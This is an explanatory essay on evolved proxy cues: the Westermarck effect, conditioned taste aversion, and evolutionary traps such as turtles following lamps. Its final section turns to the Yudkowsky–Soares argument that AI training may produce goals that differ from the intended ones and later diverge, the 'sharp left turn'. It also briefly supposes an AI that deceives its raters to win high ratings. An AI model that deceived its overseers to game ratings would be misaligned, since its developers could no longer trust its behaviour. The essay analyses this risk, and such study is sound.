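| Moral condemnation of sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sex with the sibling, rated on a scale (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Without the maternal cue, people were more altruistic and more sexually averse toward a sibling the longer they had lived together. With the cue, altruism was high however long they had lived together. Living together took 14 to 18 years to produce as strong a response as the maternal cue. If each cue acted on behaviour directly, their effects should add up. But when the maternal cue was present, the length of shared residence made no difference to either altruism or aversion. This is the main evidence that a single index underlies both. The evidence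 is weakest for moral condemnation, where the groups were small and the interaction between the two cues was not statistically significant.

Everyone in the group with the maternal cue was, by definition, describing a full or half sibling. The other group included step-siblings and adoptive siblings, who had usually spent fewer years in the household. Perhaps people simply treat someone differently when they know that the person is not a blood relative. Lieberman and colleagues tested this among younger siblings by controlling for their beliefs about kinship. Years of shared residence still predicted all three measures of aversion, but the correlation with altruism fell to 0.12, just short of significance.

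A more direct check used only older step-siblings and adoptive siblings, whom participants knew to be unrelated to them. Years of living together still correlated with altruism (0.38, 22 pairs) and with men's disgust (0.47, 16 pairs), but the samples are so small that these results are suggestive at best.

Lieberman and colleagues found that only years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex predicted disapproval of incest. This is evidence against another explanation, that long shared residence is a sign of a stable or traditional family, which might teach its children to disapprove of incest. If that were the explanation, years with a sibling of either sex should predict disapproval.

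Later work supports the part of the model that concerns altruism. *Coresidence duration and cues of maternal investment regulate sibling altruism across cultures* reports six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Both cues predicted altruism towards siblings, while seeing one's father care for a newborn had no effect. This fits the idea that the maternal cue evolved because it was reliable, since a woman's baby is certainly hers but a man's may not be. These studies tested altruism, so they do not show whether the results for sexual aversion would hold up as well.

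The two-cue model may also help with a puzzle that Wolf could not solve. When the wife was the younger partner, the strength of the effect depended on her age at adoption and hardly at all on her husband's, as long as he was less than eight years older. This suggests that she felt the aversion. But wives had so little power in these families that Wolf thinks their husbands must have felt it too. On the two-cue model, a boy who saw his mother nursing his future wife would have received the maternal cue whether he was two or six. His wife could not have received that cue about him, so her response would have depended on the years they lived together.

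The evidence for a sensitive period like the chick's is less clear. Wolf found the strongest effect when the couple met before the age of three, but Lieberman and colleagues found that total years together generally predicted people's responses better than the age at which they began living together. Neither data set separates starting age from duration well, because children who meet earlier usually also live together longer.

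### Attraction among kibbutz peers

Shepher had counted marriages, but Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 men and women from 22 kibbutzim about what they had felt toward the peers they grew up with. All had lived in the communal system from birth until at least age six. A third reported strong attraction to at least one member of their peer group, and another 20% reported moderate attraction. About 43% had felt indifferent. Only two people, both women, described anything like sexual aversion.

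These results are a serious problem for Westermarck's original claim, but they are compatible with a weaker one. The interviewees had an average of six peers of the opposite sex, and Shor and Simchai counted them as attracted if they had desired even one. They argue that nobody is attracted to most of the people around them, so a single case is enough to refute a general aversion. This is reasonable, but a weaker effect could reduce attraction to all six peers and still leave one whom the person desired. Detecting such an effect would require comparing attraction to peers with attraction to outsiders, which Shor accepts the study did not do systematically. Some interviewees said they had felt somewhat less attraction to their peers than to other people, while about ten, mostly younger men, said there was no difference.

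Rantala and Marcinkowska (2011), in *The role of sexual imprinting and the Westermarck effect in mate choice*, review the wider evidence and conclude that growing up together reduces desire but does not eliminate it. They also caution that interviewers may hear what they expect, and that interviewees may exaggerate to please the interviewer. Shor answers that many interviewees had grown up thinking attraction to a peer was abnormal, so they were more likely to hide it than to invent it.

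Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell raised a different objection, that many of the interviewees had grown up when kibbutz families were already becoming more conventional. Shor and Simchai (2012) reply in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* that they excluded anyone who slept at home before the age of six.

In a 2012 survey, Lieberman and Lobel asked 49 people raised in kibbutzim how they would feel about kissing or having sex with each peer of the opposite sex. On a scale from −10 for strong aversion to 10 for strong attraction, the men in their two samples averaged −2.05 and −1.39. Men who had lived with a woman for longer found her less attractive, as Westermarck would have expected. Among women, longer co-residence went with greater attraction, which neither his hypothesis nor the two-cue model explains. Shor notes that the survey measured present feelings, often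 many years after the peer group had split up, and that an average can hide strong attraction to one person.

A trained caregiver looked after the children instead of their mothers, so the absence of the maternal cue might explain why the effect was so weak. But Lieberman and colleagues estimate that 14 to 18 years of living together should have been enough to make up for this, and most of the interviewees had stayed in the same group until they were 18. The result is still consistent with their model if only years of shared *parental* care count as living together, which is how they define that cue.

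### Could the taboo be doing the work?

Shepher believed that kibbutz parents would have welcomed marriages between peers, and that only an inner aversion could therefore explain why there were so few. Shor finds almost no support for the claim about parents. Shepher's only evidence was a parent's joke about a boy found in a girl's bed, whereas several researchers who studied kibbutzim in the 1950s and 1960s described strong disapproval of sex between peers. Half of the people Shor and Simchai interviewed said they had not wanted to damage the group's unity, and about a third mentioned negative messages about relationships within it. Evidence from the kibbutz therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of a shared childhood from the effect of social pressure.

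The Taiwanese marriages are a better test of whether growing up together reduces attraction without a prohibition, because the families demanded that the couples have sex and children. Shor accepts that the results from Taiwan and Lebanon suggest it may. He adds that the cause could be habituation, the ordinary loss of interest in something familiar, which requires no special mechanism for detecting kin.

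Habituation explains the Taiwanese figures about as well as Westermarck's hypothesis does, but it fits the results of Lieberman and colleagues less well. If siblings simply got tired of each other, more years together should reduce desire whether or not the older one had seen their mother with the younger one as a baby. Habituation also does not explain why living together longer makes people more willing to donate a kidney to a sibling.

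The incest taboo does seem to add to any aversion produced by growing up together. Kibbutz children spent much more time with their peers than with their brothers and sisters, so on Westermarck's account they should have objected at least as strongly to sex with a peer as to sex with a sibling. But in Lieberman and Lobel's survey, they judged sex between siblings far more harshly, giving it an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong), compared with 8.9 for sex between two kibbutz classmates. Seeing their siblings with their mother in the afternoons might explain part of the gap, but knowing who their siblings are and what other people think of incest probably explains much of it.

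Westermarck also claimed that the aversion gave rise to the taboo. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that the aversion cannot explain the taboo, because it concerns a person's own behaviour towards people they grew up with, while the taboo concerns everyone's behaviour towards their siblings. Even if he is right, the aversion could still be real.

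Some critics think the debate rests on too few societies. Read (2014), in *Incest Taboos and Kinship*, complains that two books defending Westermarck cite Taiwan, the kibbutzim and Lebanon but omit groups that other researchers have offered as counter-evidence, among them the Samaritans, the Arapesh of New Guinea and the Zikri Baluch of Pakistan. The complaint is fair, but a custom of marrying childhood companions would not by itself refute the hypothesis, because the Taiwanese had such a custom too. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing marriages between childhood companions with other marriages in the same society.

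### Faces that resemble family

In *Westermarck, Freud, and the Incest Taboo*, Fraley and Marks (2010) tried to revive part of Freud's view with three experiments. They reasoned that if people have an unconscious mechanism for avoiding relatives, reminders of family should reduce attraction even when the reminders go unnoticed.

In the first experiment, 74 students rated the sexual attractiveness of strangers' faces on a scale from 1 to 7. Before each face, a photograph flashed for 17 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to report seeing it. Half of the students saw their own opposite-sex parent, while the other half saw the same photographs, which to them showed someone else's parent. Students who saw their own parent gave the strangers higher ratings on average (3.82 against 3.56).

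In the second experiment, Fraley and Marks blended up to 45% of each student's own face into faces of the opposite sex. Students found these blends more attractive than other students found the same images. The third experiment, with 39 students, used faces that contained none of the student's own features. When the experimenters told students that the faces included their features and were meant to look like relatives, the students found them less attractive.

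Fraley and Marks conclude that people are drawn to those who resemble their family but hold back because of a conscious taboo. They explain the low marriage rate in the kibbutz by habituation. The experiments were small, with only 40 students in the second. Oddly, those students also gave higher ratings to versions of the faces that contained none of their own, probably because they had already seen the blended versions.

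A bigger difficulty is that the experiments tested a cue that the two-cue model does not depend on. In the model Lieberman and colleagues describe, each *familiar* person has an index that rises with the sight of maternal care and with years of living together. They list facial resemblance only as a possible extra cue, with a question mark. A stranger whose face is shown after a glimpse of the participant's father has never lived with the participant, so the model gives no clear reason to expect aversion.

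Animals can also be attracted to a familiar type while avoiding familiar individuals. Rantala and Marcinkowska describe experiments in which Japanese quail avoided mating with the birds they had grown up with but liked birds that resembled them. In one of them, which Fraley and Marks also cite, the quail responded most to first or second cousins. The same could be true of people, although Rantala and Marcinkowska find little good evidence that people choose partners who look like their parents. A journal retracted one prominent study of the question because of serious flaws in its data and analysis.

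### Most animals do not seem to avoid relatives

Across 88 species, including humans, animals on average neither avoided nor preferred relatives as mates, according to Cosmos' *Animals don't mind inbreeding*. The article reports the results of a 2021 paper by de Boer, Vega-Trejo and colleagues. Westermarck's defenders have often cited other species as support, since most animals should have some way of avoiding inbreeding if it is harmful everywhere. *Meta-analytic evidence that animals rarely avoid inbreeding* tested this expectation by combining 677 results from 139 experimental studies, some of which found that animals avoided relatives and some that they preferred them.

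Some animals don't avoid mating with relatives, and there are several possible reasons. An animal that rejects a relative may not find another mate. Mating with a relative also helps that relative reproduce and so spreads some of the genes they share, which can outweigh moderate harm to the offspring. And animals that rarely meet their relatives as adults have no use for a mechanism to recognise them. Pike, Cornwallis and Griffin, in *Why don’t all animals avoid inbreeding?*, examined this last explanation in 41 species and found that in some of those that mate at random, relatives were unlikely to meet.

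The meta-analysis removes one argument for the Westermarck effect, that humans must have such a mechanism because animals in general do. It does not refute the effect, since some species may avoid their relatives even though the average across many species is zero. The case for the effect must now depend on direct evidence from people and on the particular circumstances of human ancestors, who had few children and stayed in contact with their siblings into adulthood.

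### How reliable, lasting and accurate is the effect?

The effect forms much less reliably than imprinting. More than half of the kibbutz interviewees had been attracted to someone they grew up with. Growing up together seems to reduce desire in many people, but the studies in Taiwan and of siblings report averages, so they do not show how many individuals are affected. The effect may well be more consistent in ordinary siblings, but they have both a shared home and a taboo, so it is hard to say how much of the result is due to the home.

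The evidence that the effect lasts is better. The Taiwanese couples had lower fertility than other couples despite years of pressure to have children. If growing up together was the reason, its influence lasted through most of their reproductive lives.

The cue fails most clearly at tracking who is actually related. Any reduction in desire produced by growing up together in the kibbutz or the Taiwanese household was toward people who were not relatives. The opposite error can happen when a brother and sister grow up in different homes. Neither has seen their mother care for the other, and they have not lived together, so under the two-cue model they should respond to each other as strangers. If they meet as adults, only the knowledge that they are related, together with the taboo, can replace the missing cues.

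## Why does one bout of sickness create a lasting food aversion?

A rat can learn to avoid a food from a single meal, whereas a chick needs at least several minutes near its mother to learn her features, and brothers and sisters may need years together before they lose sexual interest in each other. If a rat falls ill after eating something unfamiliar, it will usually refuse that food afterwards, even if something else made it ill. Psychologists call this conditioned taste aversion. The target is harmful food, and the proxy cue is the taste of whatever the rat ate before it got sick.

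The rat has to pick out one taste from everything else that happened in the hours before it fell ill. It probably walked through several places, heard noises, met other rats and ate more than one food.

### Garcia and Koelling's experiment

For much of the twentieth century, most learning theorists thought an animal could link any signal it noticed with any consequence, if the two repeatedly occurred close together in time. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested this idea on thirsty rats. Each lick at a drinking tube set off a flash of light and a click, so they called the water "bright-noisy". They also made it "tasty" by adding saccharin or salt.

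Garcia and Koelling used groups of ten rats. Some groups became ill from X-rays or lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. Others received an electric shock to the feet. During training, the lithium and shock groups drank water that came with a flavour, light and noise together, so both kinds of cue preceded the illness or shock equally often. In the X-ray groups, some rats had the flavour and others had the light and noise. Afterwards, they measured how much the rats drank when the water came with only the flavour or only the light and noise.

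| Punishment during training | Flavoured water | Bright, noisy water |
|---|---|---|
| Sickness | Rats avoided it | Rats did not avoid it |
| Shock | Rats did not avoid it | Rats avoided it |

Which cue the rats learned to avoid depended on the punishment. Rats made sick avoided the flavour, while shocked rats avoided the light and noise, so the rats could notice both cues and learn from both punishments. An experiment that used only sickness could not have shown this, because taste might simply be a stronger signal than light and noise to an animal that is drinking. If that were the explanation, the shocked rats would also have avoided the flavour.

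Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers complaining of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shocked rats avoided the size and sick rats avoided the taste. This helps to rule out the explanation that sick rats ignore light and noise because these are not part of the food, since pellet size is part of the food and sick rats ignored it too.

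The result became the standard example of prepared learning, an inborn readiness to link some kinds of signals and outcomes more easily than others. Natural selection can favour such a readiness if the signal and outcome stay connected in the environment for many generations.

### Narrowing down the suspects

Taste aversion has three other unusual properties. Animals can learn it from one pairing of food and sickness, they can learn it when the sickness comes hours after the meal, and they learn it mainly about new tastes. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025) showed the effect of novelty in mice. One group drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid for the first time, while another had already drunk it on four previous days. Thirty minutes later, both groups were injected with lithium chloride to make them sick. Two days later,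 the mice that had been new to the drink strongly avoided it, while the mice that already knew it still preferred it to water.

Suppose a rat falls ill, and in the previous six hours it has encountered 30 sights and sounds, four familiar foods and one new food. Its readiness to link sickness with taste narrows these 35 possible causes to the five foods. The rat has eaten four of them before without harm, so ignoring familiar tastes leaves only the new one.

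Learning across a long delay gives a rat more possible causes of its illness to consider. If it considered only the last few minutes, it would have fewer, but the food that made it ill would rarely be among them, since many poisons take time to act. Looking further back keeps the rat from linking its illness to whatever happened just before it felt ill.

A rat could in principle find the cause by comparing many bouts of sickness, but any one of them might kill it. Learning from one pairing doesn't itself rule out any possible causes, but the rat can risk it because its other biases have already ruled out most of the wrong ones.

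Rats' eating habits make it even easier for them to identify the food that made them sick. Rats cannot vomit, but they typically eat a little of a new food and wait before eating more, so a poison is more likely to sicken them than to kill them. In 1969, the psychologist Paul Rozin found that vitamin-deficient rats offered several foods tended to eat only one at a meal. A rat that falls ill after eating two new foods can often tell which one to avoid if it ate them hours apart rather than together.

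Other animals are wary of new food too. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* describes tests on monitor lizards living beyond the range of the poisonous cane toad. About 40% of them refused a toad's leg, although they readily ate a harmless food.

### How the brain connects a meal with later sickness

A flavour is gone from the mouth long before the sickness starts, so the brain must somehow link the two. Zimmerman and colleagues compared activity across the whole brain in mice that had drunk a new flavour and mice that had drunk a familiar one. A network in the amygdala, a region involved in learning about danger, responded more strongly in the mice given the new flavour while they drank, when they felt sick and when they tasted the drink again days later.

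The researchers then recorded individual neurons in the central amygdala. The new flavour activated 34% of them, compared with 17% for a familiar flavour and 11% for water. The flavour neurons mostly went quiet once the mice stopped drinking, rather than firing until the sickness began half an hour later. The sickness then reactivated them, but had little effect on the neurons that had responded to water. The neurons that the sickness reactivated most strongly also responded more strongly to the flavour when the mice next tasted it.

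The sickness signal comes from CGRP neurons in the hindbrain. Stimulating these neurons with light, starting 30 minutes after the drink, gave healthy mice an aversion to a new flavour but not to a familiar one. Destroying the neurons impaired learning and eliminated the selective reactivation.

It is less clear how the brain marks a recent flavour so that sickness can later reactivate the neurons that responded to it. New flavours raised the activity of an enzyme, protein kinase A, in the central amygdala, and familiar flavours hardly did. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that this enzyme makes the flavour neurons easier to excite for some time afterwards. They do not yet know how well the mechanism distinguishes between new flavours in the same meal. According to The Transmitter's *‘It must be something I ate’ is hard-wired into the brain*, they were also still testing whether the reactivation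 causes the aversion or only accompanies it.

### Objections to prepared learning

Animals can connect sickness with cues other than taste. In 1978, Galef and Osborne reported that rats more readily learn to associate the look of a food with poisoning if the food also has a new taste. Some species hardly need a new taste to make this association. In 1971, Wilcoxon, Dragoin and Kral gave rats and bobwhite quail water that was both blue and sour, and made them ill half an hour later. The rats afterwards avoided sour water but not blue water. The quail avoided both, but the blue water more strongly.

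Timing may also explain part of Garcia and Koelling's result. A taste lingers in the mouth, while a flash and a click end immediately. In 1975, Krane and Wagner found that rats could learn to avoid sweet water if they were shocked some time after drinking it. So the rats' failure to connect taste with shock depends partly on when the shock comes.

Another objection is that adult rats could have learned this readiness from a lifetime of noticing that food affects the stomach. Gemberling and Domjan tested this in 1982 with one-day-old rats, which had almost no such experience. The pups already connected sickness with taste rather than surface texture, and shock with texture rather than taste.

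The review *Taste Processing* notes that taste aversion fades, like other learned associations, if the animal later tastes the food without getting sick, so it isn't a wholly separate kind of learning. Together, these findings refute the claim that a rat can connect sickness only with taste, but not the weaker claim that it connects sickness with taste much more easily than with other cues. The quail findings suggest that the cue most easily connected with sickness varies between species.

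### Blaming the wrong food

Chemotherapy often causes nausea, so patients who eat before treatment can come to dislike a food that didn't make them sick. The psychologist Ilene Bernstein tested this in 1978 with children who had cancer. According to *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, she randomly assigned outpatients on nauseating drugs either to eat Mapletoff, an ice cream flavoured with maple and black walnut, or to play with a toy. *Development of food aversions during illness* reports that some weeks later, the children who had eaten Mapletoff before treatment were much less willing than the comparison children to eat it.

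Sickness can also create aversions to familiar foods. The review *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics* describes a study of ordinary foods that children had eaten four or five hours before chemotherapy. A week later, 62.5% of those on drugs that upset the gut had developed an aversion, compared with 35.4% of those on other chemotherapy drugs. The second figure suggests that many of these aversions would have appeared without the nausea. In *Diet Quality Influences the Occurrence of Food Aversions in Women*, 24 of 73 women developed an aversion during chemotherapy for breast cancer, but the study had no comparison group without the treatment.

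*Formation of food aversions in cancer patients receiving repeated infusions of chemotherapy* followed women through eight infusions and found that their aversions to everyday foods only partly resembled those in conditioning experiments. Bernstein's ice cream experiment is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than the surveys.

Doctors can use the tendency to form aversions to new tastes to protect a patient's normal diet. Mattes (1994), in *Prevention of food aversions in cancer patients during treatment*, studied 209 patients and gave some of them a "scapegoat" before their first treatments: a fruit drink, a piece of halva or an odour. Patients who came to dislike the scapegoat developed 30% fewer aversions to their normal foods than the other patients. The drink worked best. The average benefit of offering a scapegoat is probably smaller, because the 30% figure covers only the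 patients who came to dislike it.

An aversion can also spread from a harmful food to harmless ones that resemble it. *The impacts of a toxic invasive prey species* (2016) reports that 85% of lace monitors from places without cane toads would eat a frog. After a single toxic meal of toad, all the monitors refused toads, and only 40% still ate frogs. For a lizard with plenty of other prey, avoiding toads matters more than losing frogs as food. Losing a harmless food is worse for a cancer patient who is already losing weight.

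### Teaching predators to avoid cane toads

People brought cane toads to Australia in 1935 to control beetles in sugar cane, and the toads have been spreading across the tropical north ever since. Eating an adult toad can kill a large predator within minutes, before the predator can learn to avoid toads. Conservationists have therefore tried giving predators a toad they can survive eating before they encounter a lethal one.

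*Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator* (O'Donnell, Webb and Shine, 2010) describes a trial with northern quolls, carnivorous marsupials about the size of a cat. The researchers fed 31 young captive-bred quolls a tiny dead toad laced with a nausea-inducing drug, left another 31 untrained, and released them all with radio collars where toads were common. Estimated daily survival was 88% for trained males and 58% for untrained males, compared with 94% for trained females and 84% for untrained females. These estimates are rough because some collars fell off and some quolls left the area. Toads killed at least seven quolls, five of them untrained males. The researchers followed each animal for only a week on average, so the trial shows that training helped at the first encounters but reveals little about how long the effect lasted.

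A larger trial in the wild failed to protect quolls from toads. In *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level*, Indigo (2023) spread training baits among three quoll populations and left four others untreated. After the toads arrived, quoll numbers fell by 65% at the untreated sites and by 94% at the treated ones. Most trained quolls had lost their aversion within 120 days. The dose of the drug may have been too low, and because Indigo had not assigned the sites at random, the treated populations may have been in more danger from the start.

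Experiments on yellow-spotted monitors, a kind of goanna (a large lizard), suggest that the protection a taste aversion gives may depend on how closely the training food resembles live prey. In *Eliciting conditioned taste aversion in lizards*, Ward-Fear, Thomas and colleagues (2016) fed eight goannas a sausage of toad meat laced with lithium chloride. One goanna clawed at a caged toad 419 times in an hour before training and not at all afterwards. Yet within 60 days of release, toads had killed three of the eight trained goannas and four of eight untrained ones. Goannas often attack in response to movement, and the researchers suspect that a sausage was too unlike a live toad for the lizards to recognise the danger in time.

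The same group had more success when it offered free-ranging goannas live toads small enough for the lizards to survive eating (Ward-Fear, Pearson and colleagues, 2016, *Ecological immunization*). At one site, nine of 16 trained goannas lived longer than 110 days, compared with one of 31 untrained goannas. However, the goannas in effect chose their own groups, because the study counted those that bit the toad as trained and those that ignored it as untrained. At a second site, where toads arrived later and in smaller numbers, training made no clear difference.

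Temperament clearly affects survival. *Predators learning to avoid toxic invasive prey* (Ward-Fear, Brown and Shine, 2020), a later analysis, separated the lizards that had fled from the toad from those that had inspected and rejected it. Lizards that ate the toad survived better than those that fled, and those that rejected it survived best, without any training. One might have expected lizards willing to bite a toad to be in more danger, which would have made the training look less effective than it was.

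Comparing whole populations avoids the problem of lizards choosing their own group. In *Teacher toads*, Ward-Fear, Bunuba Rangers and colleagues (2024) released more than 200,000 eggs, tadpoles and young toads shortly before the adult toads arrived. They treated three of seven sites, according to Scientific American's *Releasing Baby Cane Toads Teaches Predators to Avoid Toxic Adults*. Molloy (2024), in *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads*, reports that goanna numbers fell by up to 94% at the untreated sites, while at the treated sites they ended at between 35% and 140% of their earlier level. The difference is large, though the study covered only seven sites. Toads that breed at a site may also keep producing small toads that the next generation of goannas can learn from.

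Freshwater crocodiles seem to learn to avoid toads after eating toad carcasses that make them sick. In *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) hung 2,395 toad carcasses with the poison glands removed and lithium chloride, which causes nausea, injected. At one isolated set of pools, crocodiles took 96% of the toad baits on the first day and 26% on the fifth. They still took 76% of the chicken necks hanging beside the toads on the fifth day, so the drop wasn't because they were full.

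The table shows the share of the local crocodile population found dead each year at a site baited in September and October 2021 and at a nearby site without baits.

| Site | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baited | 30% | about 6% | 11% |
| Not baited | 20% | 40% | 36% |

The baits probably reduced crocodile deaths, but we cannot tell from the table by how much. Ward-Fear and colleagues emphasise that only 1.5% of the crocodiles at the baited site died after the baiting in 2021. That figure covers only the end of the season, and deaths earlier in the year were already well below the 2020 level. The unbaited site was also small, with six to eight deaths a year, and nobody could track individual crocodiles.

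### Taste aversion on the three tests

Taste aversion forms reliably when an animal falls ill after eating something new. Every lace monitor refused toads after one toxic meal, and most mice need only one pairing of food and illness. In surveys that Bernstein cites, 57% to 65% of college students reported a food aversion. The rest may never have been sick after eating an unfamiliar food, so these figures do not measure how often the learning fails.

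How long an aversion lasts varies widely. In one survey of 696 people, a single pairing of food and illness had produced aversions that lasted many years, whereas most of Indigo's quolls lost theirs within four months. A strong aversion tends to last because an animal that never touches the food cannot learn that it is safe. Some crocodiles that took baits in a second year had probably lost their aversion, but bait-taking fell faster than it had the first time, which suggests that some of the earlier learning remained.

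Taste aversion tracks harmful food more reliably than imprinting or the kinship cues track their targets, because the learning starts from sickness, which is closely connected with the harm. So animals can learn to avoid poisonous foods that their ancestors never met, including cane toads. Taste aversion fails when something other than food causes the sickness, as in chemotherapy, or when the first dose is fatal.

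## Which evolved cues break down, and what does that say about AI?

A rat that eats the wrong food gets sick and can learn from the mistake. With many cues, an animal gets no such warning when it is misled, so it keeps responding as its ancestors did, even where people have changed what the cue indicates.

The result is an evolutionary trap. Robertson and Horváth (2018), in *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*, call a trap ecological when animals come to prefer a worse habitat to a better one. Some traps are especially strong because they involve a supernormal stimulus, which exaggerates a cue beyond its natural range and attracts the animal more than the real thing does. For example, some birds will leave their own eggs to sit on a much larger fake one.

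### Turtles that crawl away from the sea

Loggerhead turtles hatch on the beach and have to reach the sea before they dry out or a predator finds them. They crawl towards blue and violet light and away from tall dark shapes. On an undeveloped beach at night, the horizon over the sea is brighter than the dunes, so both responses lead to the water. On a developed beach, the brightest lights may be inland, so the brightest direction is no longer a reliable guide to the sea.

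In *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026) studied 1,048 nests from which hatchlings emerged between 2018 and 2023, on a built-up stretch of the Florida coast with few natural dunes. At 377 of the nests (36%), at least five hatchlings went the wrong way. On average, 54% of the hatchlings at those 377 nests did so. Of all the hatchlings that went the wrong way, 39% eventually reached the water and 6% ended up on roads or in car parks. Hatchlings went the wrong way less often on nights with more moonlight, perhaps because lamps stand out less against a brighter sky.

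If the nests were all about the same size, roughly a fifth of the hatchlings went astray (0.36 × 0.54) and about an eighth never reached the sea, so the old cue still guided about four in five hatchlings even on this brightly lit coast.

Lamps can also mislead the turtles once they are swimming. In *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*, researchers fitted 40 green turtle hatchlings with transmitters and exposed half to artificial light. With the light on, 88% of the tracks headed towards it, and the hatchlings spent 23% longer near the shore, which probably gave predators more chances to catch them. According to the review *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems*, the effect on populations is harder to measure because turtles take decades to mature.

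### Mayflies that lay eggs on roads

Adult female mayflies live only briefly and have to find water to lay their eggs on. They find it by polarized light, whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction. Water reflects horizontally polarized light, and before people made smooth dark materials, nearly every surface that reflected it strongly was water. Asphalt also reflects it strongly, so the cue is no longer a reliable sign of water.

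Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, saw this happen beside a mountain stream near Budapest. To find out what attracted the insects, they laid different materials on the road and counted the mayflies that landed on a small patch of each. In fourteen half-minute counts one evening, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and four on aluminium foil. In a test with another species, 241 landed on the shiny black plastic and one on matt black cloth, so darkness alone did not attract them. A female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none of the eggs laid on a road survive.

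Asphalt can also be a supernormal stimulus. Robertson and Horváth report that natural water polarizes about 30% to 80% of the light it reflects, while asphalt, glass and dark cars can polarize 80% to 100%. A road can therefore attract a mayfly more strongly than the stream it came from.

A cue can be reliable on average but misleading at its extreme, and cue validity does not capture this problem. Suppose nine out of ten polarizing surfaces in a valley are water and the tenth is a road. The cue has a validity of 0.9, but a mayfly that flies to the strongest source will still choose the road, because it polarizes light more strongly than the water does.

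### Sweetness and sex

Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes how human appetites could have evolved as proxies for reproduction. No early animal could foresee that a child who eats fatty food now will live through the winter, but animals whose brains rewarded them for eating fat survived anyway. The same reasoning applies to sweetness, which marked the sugar in ripe fruit and honey. Sugar supplied energy, which was often scarce.

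Sweetness is linked to energy, and energy is linked to survival, but either link can break separately. The sweetener sucralose breaks the first because it tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Ice cream leaves the first intact, since its sweetness comes from real sugar, but the second is broken for someone who already has plenty to eat, because more energy no longer improves survival. A person who replaces sugar with sucralose may be using the break in the first link to compensate for the break in the second.

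Contraception breaks the link between sex and conception. For most of human history, the desire for sex led to children often enough, whether or not the couple wanted them. A couple using a condom knows that sex can lead to children and separates the two on purpose, whereas a turtle crawling towards a car park is making a mistake. The turtle would presumably turn round if it understood street lamps, but understanding evolution does not make people give up contraception.

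### The argument from evolution to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the human cases to argue that training an AI to behave well will not make it want to. They set out the argument in essays in 2022 and again in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One chapter has the title "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, it uses evolution to challenge the intuition that developers who keep selecting friendly AIs will end up with friendly AIs. The argument has four steps:

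1. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, either through an individual's own children or through relatives. Biologists call this measure inclusive genetic fitness.
2. People do not try to maximize their fitness. They want food, sex, company and many other things that used to go with it.
3. This difference mattered little until people could invent new options, such as contraception, that satisfied the wants without increasing fitness.
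4. AI training also selects for results. It may therefore produce a system whose goals coincide with the intended ones only until the system has new options.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares illustrates the third step with food. A taste for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily until they invented Oreos and Doritos. A small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became a large one after a "technological upgrade". In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases the book as arguing that knowing how a mind was trained does little to help predict what it will want in other circumstances.

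Yudkowsky also argues that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its goals will. Training can correct a false belief because the belief makes the AI's predictions fail, but it won't correct a wrong goal that leads to the right behaviour in training. Soares expects that an AI's abilities may at some point spread rapidly to many new fields while its good behaviour does not, which he calls the "sharp left turn".

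The argument supports the conclusion that good behaviour in training does not prove that a system has the intended goal, because one clear counterexample is enough to establish that. It gives weaker support to the more ambitious conclusion that powerful AI systems will usually go wrong, and disastrously. That would require evidence about how often such failures happen and how much they resemble the failures that AI training would produce. Most of the replies below concern the more ambitious conclusion, and Byrnes (2025) reviews them in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*.

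### Do people still want what selection favoured?

Kaj Sotala, one of the writers Byrnes discusses, rejects the first step. He argues that selection favours particular traits, which can change with the environment, and that fitness is only a measure of how strongly it favours them, not a trait itself. For example, when soot darkened English cities, birds could spot pale moths more easily, so dark moths spread. When the air became cleaner, pale moths spread again.

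Sotala argues that people still want most of what selection made them want. They still enjoy sex, want children and look after them. People also limited family size before modern contraception, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. Sotala also argues that an AI trained on one constant criterion should keep to it better than humans, whose desires come from many shifting pressures.

Sotala is right that selection for fitness need not produce a desire for fitness. But his reply shows mainly that evolved preferences persist, while the argument about AI concerns whether preferences track their target. People still like sweetness, for example, but they can now satisfy that liking with calorie-free sucralose. A developer who trains an AI on human ratings also has a constant criterion, but an AI that always pursued high ratings might deceive its raters to get them, so a constant criterion is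 reassuring only if it closely matches what the developer wants.

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, Dynomight scores how strongly modern people still pursue seven goals that probably helped their ancestors reproduce. The scores average 8.2 out of 10, with status at 10, parenting at 7 and friendship and family at 6, but Dynomight says the numbers are made up. The essay's more useful point is that the goals should be chosen because they mattered to reproduction in the ancestral environment, before looking at what people do now. Dynomight compares choosing them afterward to painting a target around an arrow that has already landed. For example, someone could observe that people spend hours watching short videos and conclude that evolution had succeeded in making them do so.

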